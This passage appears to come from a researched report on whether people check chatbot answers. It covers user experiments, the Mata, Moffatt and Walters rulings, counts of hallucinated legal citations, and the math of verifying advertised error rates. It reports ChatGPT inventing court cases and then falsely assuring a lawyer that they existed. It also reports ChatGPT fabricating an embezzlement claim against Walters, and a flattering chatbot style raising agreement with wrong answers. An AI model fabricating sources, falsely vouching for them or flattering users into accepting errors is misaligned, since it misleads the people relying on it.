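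Counting clicks on references also misses people who check in other ways, and they seem to be the majority of those who check. Yazan and colleagues recruited 199 people through Prolific and had them answer six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could open the chatbot's links, press a button for a Google search or go anywhere else on the web, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened.

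Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages to check the chatbot's answers to all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no measurable difference to whether people checked. They were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief also led them to reject correct answers.

Checking did not clearly help either. People who opened more web pages were no more accurate. In the study's statistical model, a participant facing a typical question had about a 70% chance of being right when the chatbot was right and a 23% chance when it was wrong, compared with 25% from guessing among the four options. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict and had taken the wrong options from misleading search results, so a search often led to the same mistake. Checking would probably have helped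 more on easier questions.

Yazan and colleagues found that participants who generally used other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used them more. The difference may come from the kind of person who consults several chatbots rather than from the consulting. The findings therefore give little support to the researchers' suggestion of consulting other AI tools as a strategy.

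### Friendly answers and warnings

The style of an answer affects how much people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person submitted one question and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that this style weakens people's usual belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of human judgment.

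The researchers also tested three aids to checking: a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the information, and a button that people had to click before continuing. A fourth group had no aid. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of participants checked when they had the option. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and the icon alone did not lower it. McVerry gives no effect sizes.

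The required button provides better evidence than voluntary clicks because it was assigned at random, while people who choose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with. But because the assistant was wrong every time, a button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking helps people tell good answers from bad ones.

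Yazan and colleagues included correct answers as well as wrong ones, and gave half of their participants a "warm" chatbot. It gave the same information as the neutral one but added emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Based on the study's statistical model, when the chatbot was wrong, a typical participant's chance of agreeing with it was about 35% with the neutral version and 53% with the warm one (p = 0.03). This is a large effect, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement overall, but the effect was not statistically significant across right and wrong answers together. Warmth also did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because some people switched to its answer from another wrong one.

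An institution's name might have a similar effect. A patient may assume that a hospital has approved the chatbot on its website. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies to find out how people treat such advisers, but few of the studies tested one. Most used general chatbots or simulated advice, so the effect of an institution's name remains largely unmeasured.

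The review is more informative about what prompts people to check. In a trial with medical students, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas source links were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Similarly, DeepMind's raters did better with quoted evidence than with an argument. Blanchard and colleagues think links reduce the work of checking, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without reducing that work.

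### Hiding the doubtful parts

A company could also remove doubtful statements so that users don't have to check them. Do and Geyer, who work at IBM, tested this on 148 of its employees in *Hide or Highlight* (2025). Participants read four short biographies that ChatGPT had written of people they had not heard of. On average, 43% of the claims in the original biographies were false. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open a Wikipedia link to check. The biographies came in five versions, and each participant saw the same version throughout.

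| Version of the biography | Trust in the system, out of 5 | Correct judgments | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Hiding the false parts raised trust, which was justified in this experiment because the text was more accurate. People's judgments were also better than when the false parts were highlighted, but not significantly better than with the original text. The differences in how often people opened the link could be due to chance.

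The result depends on knowing which parts are false. Human annotators had already compared each fact with the evidence, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. A real product would have to rely on a model's estimates. If a wrong estimate marked as doubtful the warning that people with weak kidneys need a lower dose of tarvexin, hiding the warning would make the answer more dangerous and might lead users to trust it more. The version with parts removed showed each gap with dots in brackets, but the vague version had no marks, so readers couldn't tell that a more precise claim had been there.

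### Whether expertise helps

Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who should be good at checking sources. Each spent half an hour on a task from their own work, thinking aloud, and was then interviewed. Nine said they did not trust language models. A few were wary because chatbots had given them invented references before, but references in a plausible academic format reassured some of the others.

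Knowing the subject helped participants mainly by letting them notice errors. They went back to the source when an answer conflicted with what they knew, misattributed a claim or didn't sound like the paper's author. Participants new to a topic often checked nothing. One had never heard of a method the chatbot described but accepted that it was useful. People therefore have the least expertise to draw on when they use a chatbot to learn about an unfamiliar subject, which is one of the main reasons for using one.

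Participants who noticed an error did not always check the answer. Six reported inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 but decided that it made no difference to the task. Another checked one quotation, found that it was roughly right, and didn't check the next two. Several said they would verify the information if they used it in a paper. That would be sensible, but the researchers worry that they may never do it. Thinking aloud reveals only conscious decisions, so the study probably missed many occasions when it didn't occur to people to check.

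In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt familiar with a topic did worse on questions the chatbot got wrong. People who knew more about how chatbots work did better on those questions, although they checked no more often than others did. They may have been better at judging what they found.

Some researchers also fail to check their references. Of the 94 researchers who gave usable replies to a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 (41.5%) said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. Most respondents got their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, not from a chatbot, which makes this less reckless. More worryingly, 13 of the 75 who used AI tools cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

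Of 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, so the true share among similar reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. People also tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so actual checking may be rarer than reported.

The researchers also examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight computer-science conferences. With 16 assistants working for a month, they confirmed 739 invalid references, about one in 3,000. These appeared in 1.07% of the papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. AI tools are a plausible cause of the increase, but people were already making such mistakes in the earlier years with little help from AI. The most widespread error, a wrong title for a paper called AugMix, appeared in 16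 papers and may have come from a faulty citation button on a conference website.

A reviewer can therefore reasonably ignore references. The papers had about 39 references each, so at one minute per reference, a reviewer would need roughly 60 hours to find one published paper with an invalid reference. The search compared only titles, so it could not detect citations to real papers that don't support the claims citing them, which would take far longer to find. For invented titles, an automatic check at submission makes more sense, and 70% of the survey's respondents strongly supported one.

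### Misplaced trust or saved effort

People may leave a link unopened because they wrongly think the answer is reliable, or because they have good reason to think a check isn't worth the trouble. A check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the cost of acting on the error and c is the cost of checking. Suppose an answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, and a two-minute check would catch three quarters of errors. The check pays off only if an error would cost more than 2 / (0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 67 minutes, or something equally bad. For a quiz question it isn't worth it, but for the woman with weak kidneys it clearly is.

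Users with misplaced trust underestimate p, while those saving effort may estimate it well but decide that the stakes are too small to justify checking. Both groups leave links unopened and both may be highly satisfied, so the results from the 12 undergraduates can't distinguish them.

Yazan and colleagues favour trust as the explanation for whether people check a chatbot's answers. In their model, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages, with the odds falling by a factor of about 15 for each standard deviation of trust. That figure applies to an individual's odds, in a group where most people checked either always or never. A standard approximation puts the average effect across the group at a little more than a halving of the odds. The researchers measured trust after the questions, when people who had checked would have discovered that the chatbot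 was often wrong. This could have lowered the trust they reported, so part of the relationship may reflect the effect of checking on trust.

The payments in the same experiment gave people little reason to check. A correct answer earned a bonus of 10 pence, equal to 29 seconds of their base pay of £12.50 an hour. Since the chatbot was right half the time, even a perfect check would earn someone who otherwise followed it only 5 pence more on average, or about 14 seconds' pay. The 63 people who opened no web pages may therefore have been sensible to save the effort. The payments can't explain why 82 others checked every question.

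A wish to save effort could also explain why the academics who distrusted chatbots still postponed checking. It doesn't fit the DeepMind raters who relied too much on the AI rater's arguments even though accurate verdicts could have doubled their pay.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to measure what people believe as well as what they do. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (suspecting that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). In their table of the 18 studies, all examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined scepticism. None examined both scepticism and verification, so none can show whether people who left an answer unchecked had doubted it.

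A better experiment would, before letting people check an answer, ask them how likely it was to be wrong, then record every page they opened. The researchers would randomly vary the reward for a correct decision, how hard the relevant passage was to reach, and whether people were told the chatbot's true error rate. If people skip checking mainly because they trust the chatbot too much, their estimates should be too low, and they should check more once they learn the true rate. If they are saving effort, their estimates should be roughly right, and they should check more when the reward is higher or the passage is one click away.

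The experiment should also vary the topic. None of the 18 studies compared how carefully people check risky and harmless information, so they can't show whether a patient would check a dose more often than the answer to a quiz question.

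## Court rulings on who should have checked

People who act on a wrong answer usually bear the loss themselves. When someone else is harmed, or the user tries to recover the loss, a court may have to decide who should have checked the answer. Three early rulings differed. A New York judge penalised lawyers who had filed invented cases, a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, and a Georgia judge cleared OpenAI after ChatGPT produced a false accusation of a crime against a radio host.

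### Invented cases in New York

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought of as a "super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* that Schwartz asked it to argue the point, then to "provide case law", then to "show me more cases". ChatGPT made up the cases it gave him. In March 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief that cited them. LoDuca had read the brief for style but had not looked at any of the cases.

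An American case citation tells the reader where to find a decision. "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. He looked there for the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the main invented case, and could not find it. Castel later ordered the lawyers to produce copies of nine decisions, which would have taken less than ten minutes to look up at a minute each.

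That would have shown which cases existed, but not whether they supported the argument. For example, the invented *Varghese* opinion cited a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, but someone had to read that decision to find that it was about penalties for lawyers' misconduct and had nothing to do with the point. Reading *Varghese* itself would also have helped, because it began as a claim over one man's death and turned into a claim by another man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

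Avianca's lawyers were the first to report the problem, two weeks after the brief was filed. They had good reason to look up every case because each one counted against their client, but few chatbot users have an opponent who checks the chatbot's answers.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. ChatGPT had not searched either one. It produced this reply the same way it had produced the case, by predicting likely text, so the reply was not independent evidence that the case existed.

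Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who files a legal argument, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that it has a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and made misleading statements after others questioned the cases. If they had admitted the mistake promptly, he wrote, the record would "look quite different". The ruling therefore concerns dishonesty as much as failure to check. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

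### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

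In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers (2024), answered that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also denied that it was liable for what the chatbot told people, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as if it were a separate legal entity.

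The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (By the decision's own figures, the damages are $20 too low. The tickets add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the cheaper outbound ticket to $464.23, not $474.23.)

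Rivers had to decide whether it was reasonable to trust the chatbot, not whether a check was worth the effort. Checking would have taken one click, with hundreds of dollars at stake, but customers have no reason to check an answer unless something makes them doubt it. Someone who did click would have found two conflicting rules and would still have had to ask the airline which one applied. Air Canada knew its own policy and could correct the chatbot once for everyone. Moffatt did phone an Air Canada employee that day to ask how large the discount was. There was no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the flight, but a less sympathetic tribunal might have given more weight to the missed opportunity.

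The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it never filed and giving no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the exchange took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers's reasoning applies either way, because he held that a company is responsible for all information on its website. But he mentions no warning beside the chatbot, so he did not have to decide whether one would have made Moffatt's trust unreasonable.

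### A false accusation in Georgia

Mark Walters hosts radio shows about gun rights. In May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was looking into a lawsuit that the gun-rights group Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes in detail what happened next, but from OpenAI's side as the defendant.

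Riehl first pasted passages from the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and pasted a link to the complaint instead. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When he pasted the link again, it apologised and summarised an invented lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When he asked further questions, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

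Riehl was unusually well placed to check this. He had the real complaint, sat on the foundation's board and knew that Walters had never been its treasurer. He searched for news of the accusation and found none, then looked up the case number and found an unrelated case. The head of the foundation told him by phone that the story was made up. Asking the chatbot again failed here too: when Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it still answered that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint" against Walters. Riehl never published the accusation.

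Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that the law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer to state "actual facts" about Walters. A line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and OpenAI's terms of use contained a similar warning. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit he was asking about. He had seen it invent things before, and he admitted that he knew this answer was false.

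It is hard to tell how much the general warnings mattered, because Riehl had so many other reasons for doubt. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if such warnings are enough on their own, nobody can win a case like this. He thinks Walters's claim was too weak to teach much about stronger ones. According to a footnote in OpenAI's memorandum, even Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. A reader without the complaint could easily have believed the same.

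Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who said the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. Cason answered that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Plaintiffs will rarely be able to show this when a model writes an answer on demand and nobody at the company sees it first.

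The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it.

However, the warnings were addressed to Riehl. Walters, the person accused, could not check an answer on someone else's screen. A warning protects the person accused only if the reader acts on it. If an employer had asked about Walters, believed the answer and turned him down for a job, Walters would have had a much stronger claim but might never have known he had one.

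### Newer cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). In October 2026, Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US cases out of 2,184. The US share is high partly because American court records are easy to search.

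The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, but some of it may be due to delays in finding cases. The database gained 1,644 cases between mid-December and late November, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. Most of the other 250 or so are probably older cases that he found late, and he will presumably find more from recent months too.

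Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, which is true compared with the millions of documents that people file in court each year. But the database can include only errors that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. It also includes some cases in which, Charlotin explains, AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Invented cases are the easiest errors for an opponent to catch. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the database's count will fall faster than the number of errors. Specialist legal tools that retrieve real documents also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for them.

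Penalties can go well beyond a fine. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Some lawyers fail to check even after being caught. In June 2026 Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt reported that lawyers for an American anti-pornography group had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more.

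One US state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This adds little to lawyers' ordinary duty, but it spells out what a reasonable inquiry includes, which matters for people who represent themselves. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and self-represented people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. Someone without legal training can look up a citation but may not be able to tell whether the decision supports the argument.

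The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A wider tally of suspected and confirmed cases across the UK reached 100 in October, according to the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). People can now come across invented cases without opening a chatbot. In one English case, a senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court. It apparently came from an AI answer generated during a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

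Bot Mutiny recounts another English case, this one about an assault. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in the case and asked it for a victim statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence. Only the mother could have checked whether the statement expressed what she felt, because an opponent could not look that up. The Court of Appeal condemned this way of preparing a witness statement but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

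Courts have decided far fewer claims by people an AI system described falsely. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a suit by Jeffery Battle, a technologist whom Microsoft's Bing confused with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. This kind of error is harder to spot than the one about Walters, because a source about the real conviction would seem to support the answer. The court sent the dispute to arbitration, so it did not rule on who should have checked. The activist Robby Starbuck sued in April 2025 over a chatbot's statement that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and the parties settled four months later.

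Walters would probably have lost in England too. Tedone (2026) notes that a claimant there must show serious harm, which is difficult when the only reader saw at once that the statement was wrong. She also doubts that courts will always give warnings this much weight as AI becomes more accurate and people rely on it at work. Once the answers are nearly always right, a warning that was plainly justified in 2023 may look like a formality, and a reader may reasonably ignore it.

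### Warnings that ask users to check

Developers' warnings leave the final check to the user. In the terms that Riehl accepted in 2023, OpenAI told him to evaluate the accuracy of ChatGPT's output "as appropriate for your use case", including by human review. In an earlier motion in the Walters case, the company argued that there was "near universal consensus" that responsible use includes checking facts before using or sharing them.

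*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects the warnings that several developers displayed. In May 2024, Google told users that Gemini "may display inaccurate info, including about people, so double-check its responses". It offered a button that searches the web for similar content, but cautioned that this content might contradict Gemini's statement, so users had to check the search results too. By then, OpenAI had shortened the line under ChatGPT's text box to "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The new version no longer mentions errors about people.

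Users can follow this advice when they have an independent source to compare the answer with and know how to read it. Schwartz was researching an unfamiliar area of law, but he could look up cases on free websites and had enough legal training to read them. Riehl had the complaint and inside knowledge of the foundation.

Users have little way to check some other claims. Only Air Canada could settle which of its two rules applied. A search that finds no record of a crime by a private person doesn't prove there was none, especially if the chatbot's answer describes a lawsuit filed that week. The invented tarvexin trial in Oulu presents the same problem. A general warning doesn't help users decide which claims to check, because the same warning appears under a correct sum and a false accusation. Checking everything would use up most of the time the chatbot saved, and few users check nearly that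 much.

ChatGPT's reply that it could not open Riehl's link was far more useful, because it identified a particular answer as unreliable. But ChatGPT wrote the summary anyway. OpenAI knew that this version of ChatGPT could not open any link, so it could have tried to stop the model from claiming to have read one. That would not have required monitoring the accuracy of all output in real time, which OpenAI's expert testified is not technically feasible. Recognising every request to read a link is harder than it sounds, but much easier than checking facts about the world. Walters might have done better on negligence with an expert who made this argument.

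The rulings give the woman with weak kidneys a better claim against the hospital than against the developer. If she took the 40 milligrams its chatbot recommended and became ill, the hospital could point out that the answer linked to the leaflet, which gives the lower limit, but Rivers rejected almost the same defence from Air Canada. A prominent warning to ask a pharmacist would help the hospital, though it is unclear how much. *Walters* gives little guidance on a claim against the developer, because that case was about reputation and the answer in it had caused no harm.

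### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose making developers legally responsible for accuracy. They worry more about what they call careless speech than about invented court cases. Careless speech includes small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and one-sided answers in a confident tone. Suppose a chatbot tells millions of students that historians have settled a question they still dispute. No student has a loss to sue over, but Wachter and colleagues argue that such errors gradually damage education, science and public debate.

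They searched European Union law for duties to tell the truth and found only a few. Most cover particular professions, sectors or public bodies, and many are vague. The most promising precedent they found is a decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search box. As with chatbot answers, software generates these suggestions and no employee writes them.

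The proposed duty would apply to developers of general-purpose models and to commercial products built on them. It would require minimising careless speech, bringing models closer to reliable sources, and drawing on a range of views through open, democratic processes. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to a duty to take care than a guarantee that every sentence is true. Developers are a sensible target because they can change the model for all its users, while a warning leaves each user to do the same checking.

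One difficulty is who would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues criticise language models for treating whatever appears most often in their training text as true. But requiring a representative range of sources also gives weight to how many people hold a view. That is reasonable for a disputed question in history but dangerous for a drug dose. Even specialists often disagree about whether a claim is accurate, as NewsBench found with political news. A regulator could avoid most of these disputes by enforcing the duty only in clear cases, such as citations to decisions that don't exist, but it would then miss most of the subtle errors the proposal is meant to address.

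The free speech objection is most serious in the United States. Walters had to meet a demanding standard even though the statement accused him of a crime. A general duty would also cover false statements that harm nobody in particular, which American law often protects so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs. It is unsettled how far that protection extends to a model's output, but the practical danger exists either way. A government that can punish a developer for false answers about a war or an epidemic can push it towards the official account, or the developer might make its model refuse such questions. Democratic processes offer some protection, but a majority can be wrong about a fact. A duty to test models and publish the results would give officials much less control over individual answers.

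The strictest version of the duty would be to have a person check every claim, which would cost too much. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each received one answer a week with seven factual claims, and a person took 2.4 minutes to check each claim, the work would take 140 million hours a week, or 3.5 million people working full time. AI raters cost much less but miss some errors. A company like OpenAI can afford to check samples and correct the patterns of error it finds, and it already does some of this. Smaller developers might struggle to afford it. Goldman raises a similar concern about judging negligence by industry standards, since OpenAI in effect sets the standard and will probably always meet it.

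The law could instead require developers to correct errors that people report, which would at least give someone like Walters a way to complain. But a developer can't withdraw a model's statement as a newspaper withdraws an article. The day after the original exchange, Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts again, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation. If Walters had complained then, OpenAI would have had no published page to correct, and one answer without the accusation would not have shown that the error was gone.

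## A medical software company's advertised error rate

Walters sued over one false answer and could not show what a careful developer would have done differently. A company that advertises an error rate makes a more definite promise, which a regulator can enforce. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over its advertised error rate. He called the settlement the first of its kind, according to Healthcare Dive.

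Pieces, based in Dallas, sold hospitals software that reads a patient's electronic record and drafts summaries for doctors, nurses and case managers. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, and a hospital could not tell from the names how a critical error differs from a severe one.

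The state alleged that the claims may have been false, misleading or deceptive under its consumer protection law. In its press release, Paxton's office called them "likely inaccurate", a phrase that does not appear in the settlement. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement contains no finding about the true rate.

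Pieces paid no fine, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to National Law Review. It accepted duties for five years, though it can ask the state to end them after one. When it advertises an accuracy figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and advertise only what agrees with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known limitations, risks to patients and possible misuses, and give them what they need to monitor the software for patterns of error.

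### How many summaries a hospital would have to check

Suppose the software makes a severe error in a share p of its summaries, and a hospital checks n of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding no severe error is (1 − p)^n. If the hospital finds none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If one severe error turned up, the hospital would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim. A rate of 1%, closer to those OpenAI has published for ChatGPT, would take only 300 clean items.

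Five minutes is also optimistic for a patient whose record runs to hundreds of pages. A hospital that discharged 30,000 patients a year, with one summary each, would need ten years to collect enough summaries, and the company would have changed the software many times by then.

A smaller check is nearly useless for confirming the claim. After 1,000 summaries without an error, the true rate could still be 0.3%, 300 times the advertised rate. If the software were ten times worse than advertised, a check of 1,000 summaries would still find no errors about 90% of the time. In a review that Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Whitepaper* (2025) describes as "large-scale", doctors and pharmacists assessed just over 400 answers from a clinical AI tool and rated the vast majority accurate. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the error rate was below about 0.75%.

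Refuting the claim is much easier. If the advertised rate were true, a hospital would have only about a 1% chance of finding a severe error in its first 1,000 summaries. One such error would be strong evidence against the claim, if both sides agreed it was severe.

The seller has enough summaries to test the rate properly, and software can do most of the reading. Tortus, which makes a similar product, reports in *Hardening The Shell* that it ran automatic hallucination detection on more than 500,000 consultations. Finding no severe errors in that many would put the rate below 0.6 per 100,000 if the detector caught every severe error, but only below 1.2 per 100,000 if it caught half. So the seller also has to measure how many errors the detector misses, for instance by planting known ones. False alarms are a smaller problem. If the detector wrongly flagged one consultation in 1,000, people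 would have 500 to review, which would take about a week.

Even the company selling the software may not have enough evidence to confirm its error rate. When Pieces Technologies announced its millionth summary, its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was on track for less than one severe error per million. Confirming that would take three million summaries without a severe error, three times as many as the company had produced.

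### What counts as severe

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on which errors to count. Abridge, another company whose software writes clinical notes, has published guidelines for grading unsupported claims. In one example, a doctor talks about continuing a patient's metformin and monitoring a measure of blood sugar, and the software writes "diabetes" in the note. Abridge treats this as a reasonable inference but concedes that clinicians may disagree about such cases. Doctors also prescribe metformin for people who don't yet have diabetes, so the inference will sometimes be wrong. Other errors are clear, such as a note that says the patient denies chest pain when the patient had mentioned it.

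Many errors fall between these two. In an example from Tortus, a patient takes paracetamol "when needed", but the note lists 500 mg twice daily. One reviewer could call this error minor because the dose is low, while another could call it severe because the next doctor may adjust the treatment assuming that the patient takes the drug every day. The severity can also depend on the patient, as it did with the tarvexin dose.

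Suppose 100,000 summaries contain 2,000 unsupported statements, each in a different summary. Of these, 200 concern a medicine, 20 would change a patient's treatment if a doctor believed them, and one injures someone. The company could report an error rate of 2%, 0.2%, 0.02% or 0.001% for the same software, depending on which errors it counted. It could also leave out errors that a doctor corrected before signing the note, or report errors per statement instead of per summary. If each summary has 50 statements, one error per 100,000 statements is one error per 2,000 summaries.

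The duty to disclose definitions therefore helps hospitals, which can read a definition in a few minutes and decide whether it covers the errors they care about. Hospitals that use the same definition can also pool their results. Thirty hospitals could cover 300,000 summaries by checking 10,000 each, though this would still take each hospital more than 800 hours.

### Lemons and credence goods

In a 1970 paper on markets like this, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and its owner won't sell for less than $8,000. A bad car, or lemon, is worth $4,000 to a buyer, and its owner would accept $3,000. If half the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell which, a car is worth $7,000 to them on average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain,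 and buyers who realise this will pay no more than $4,000.

The same could happen with clinical software. A company that pays doctors to review its output has higher costs than one that doesn't, but both can advertise a rate of one severe error in 100,000. If hospitals can't tell which company is more careful, they have no reason to pay more for its product.

The buyer of a lemon finds out when the car breaks down, but the buyer of a credence good can't judge its quality even after using it. A driver whose car runs again after a repair doesn't know whether the car needed the new part, and patients and legal clients are often in the same position. For a single hospital, a very low advertised error rate is close to a credence good, since years of use may not reveal whether it is true. An invented detail like the Oulu trial is also close to one if the reader never has a reason to look for the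 trial.

The comparison is weaker for errors that someone notices. A doctor who has just examined a patient will probably notice a false statement about chest pain. Patients notice errors too: HIT Consultant cites a 2020 study in which 21% of patients who could read their notes perceived a mistake, and 42% of those mistakes were serious. Language models wrote few notes then, so the study also shows that people make serious errors in notes far more often than one in 100,000, at least in the patients' judgment.

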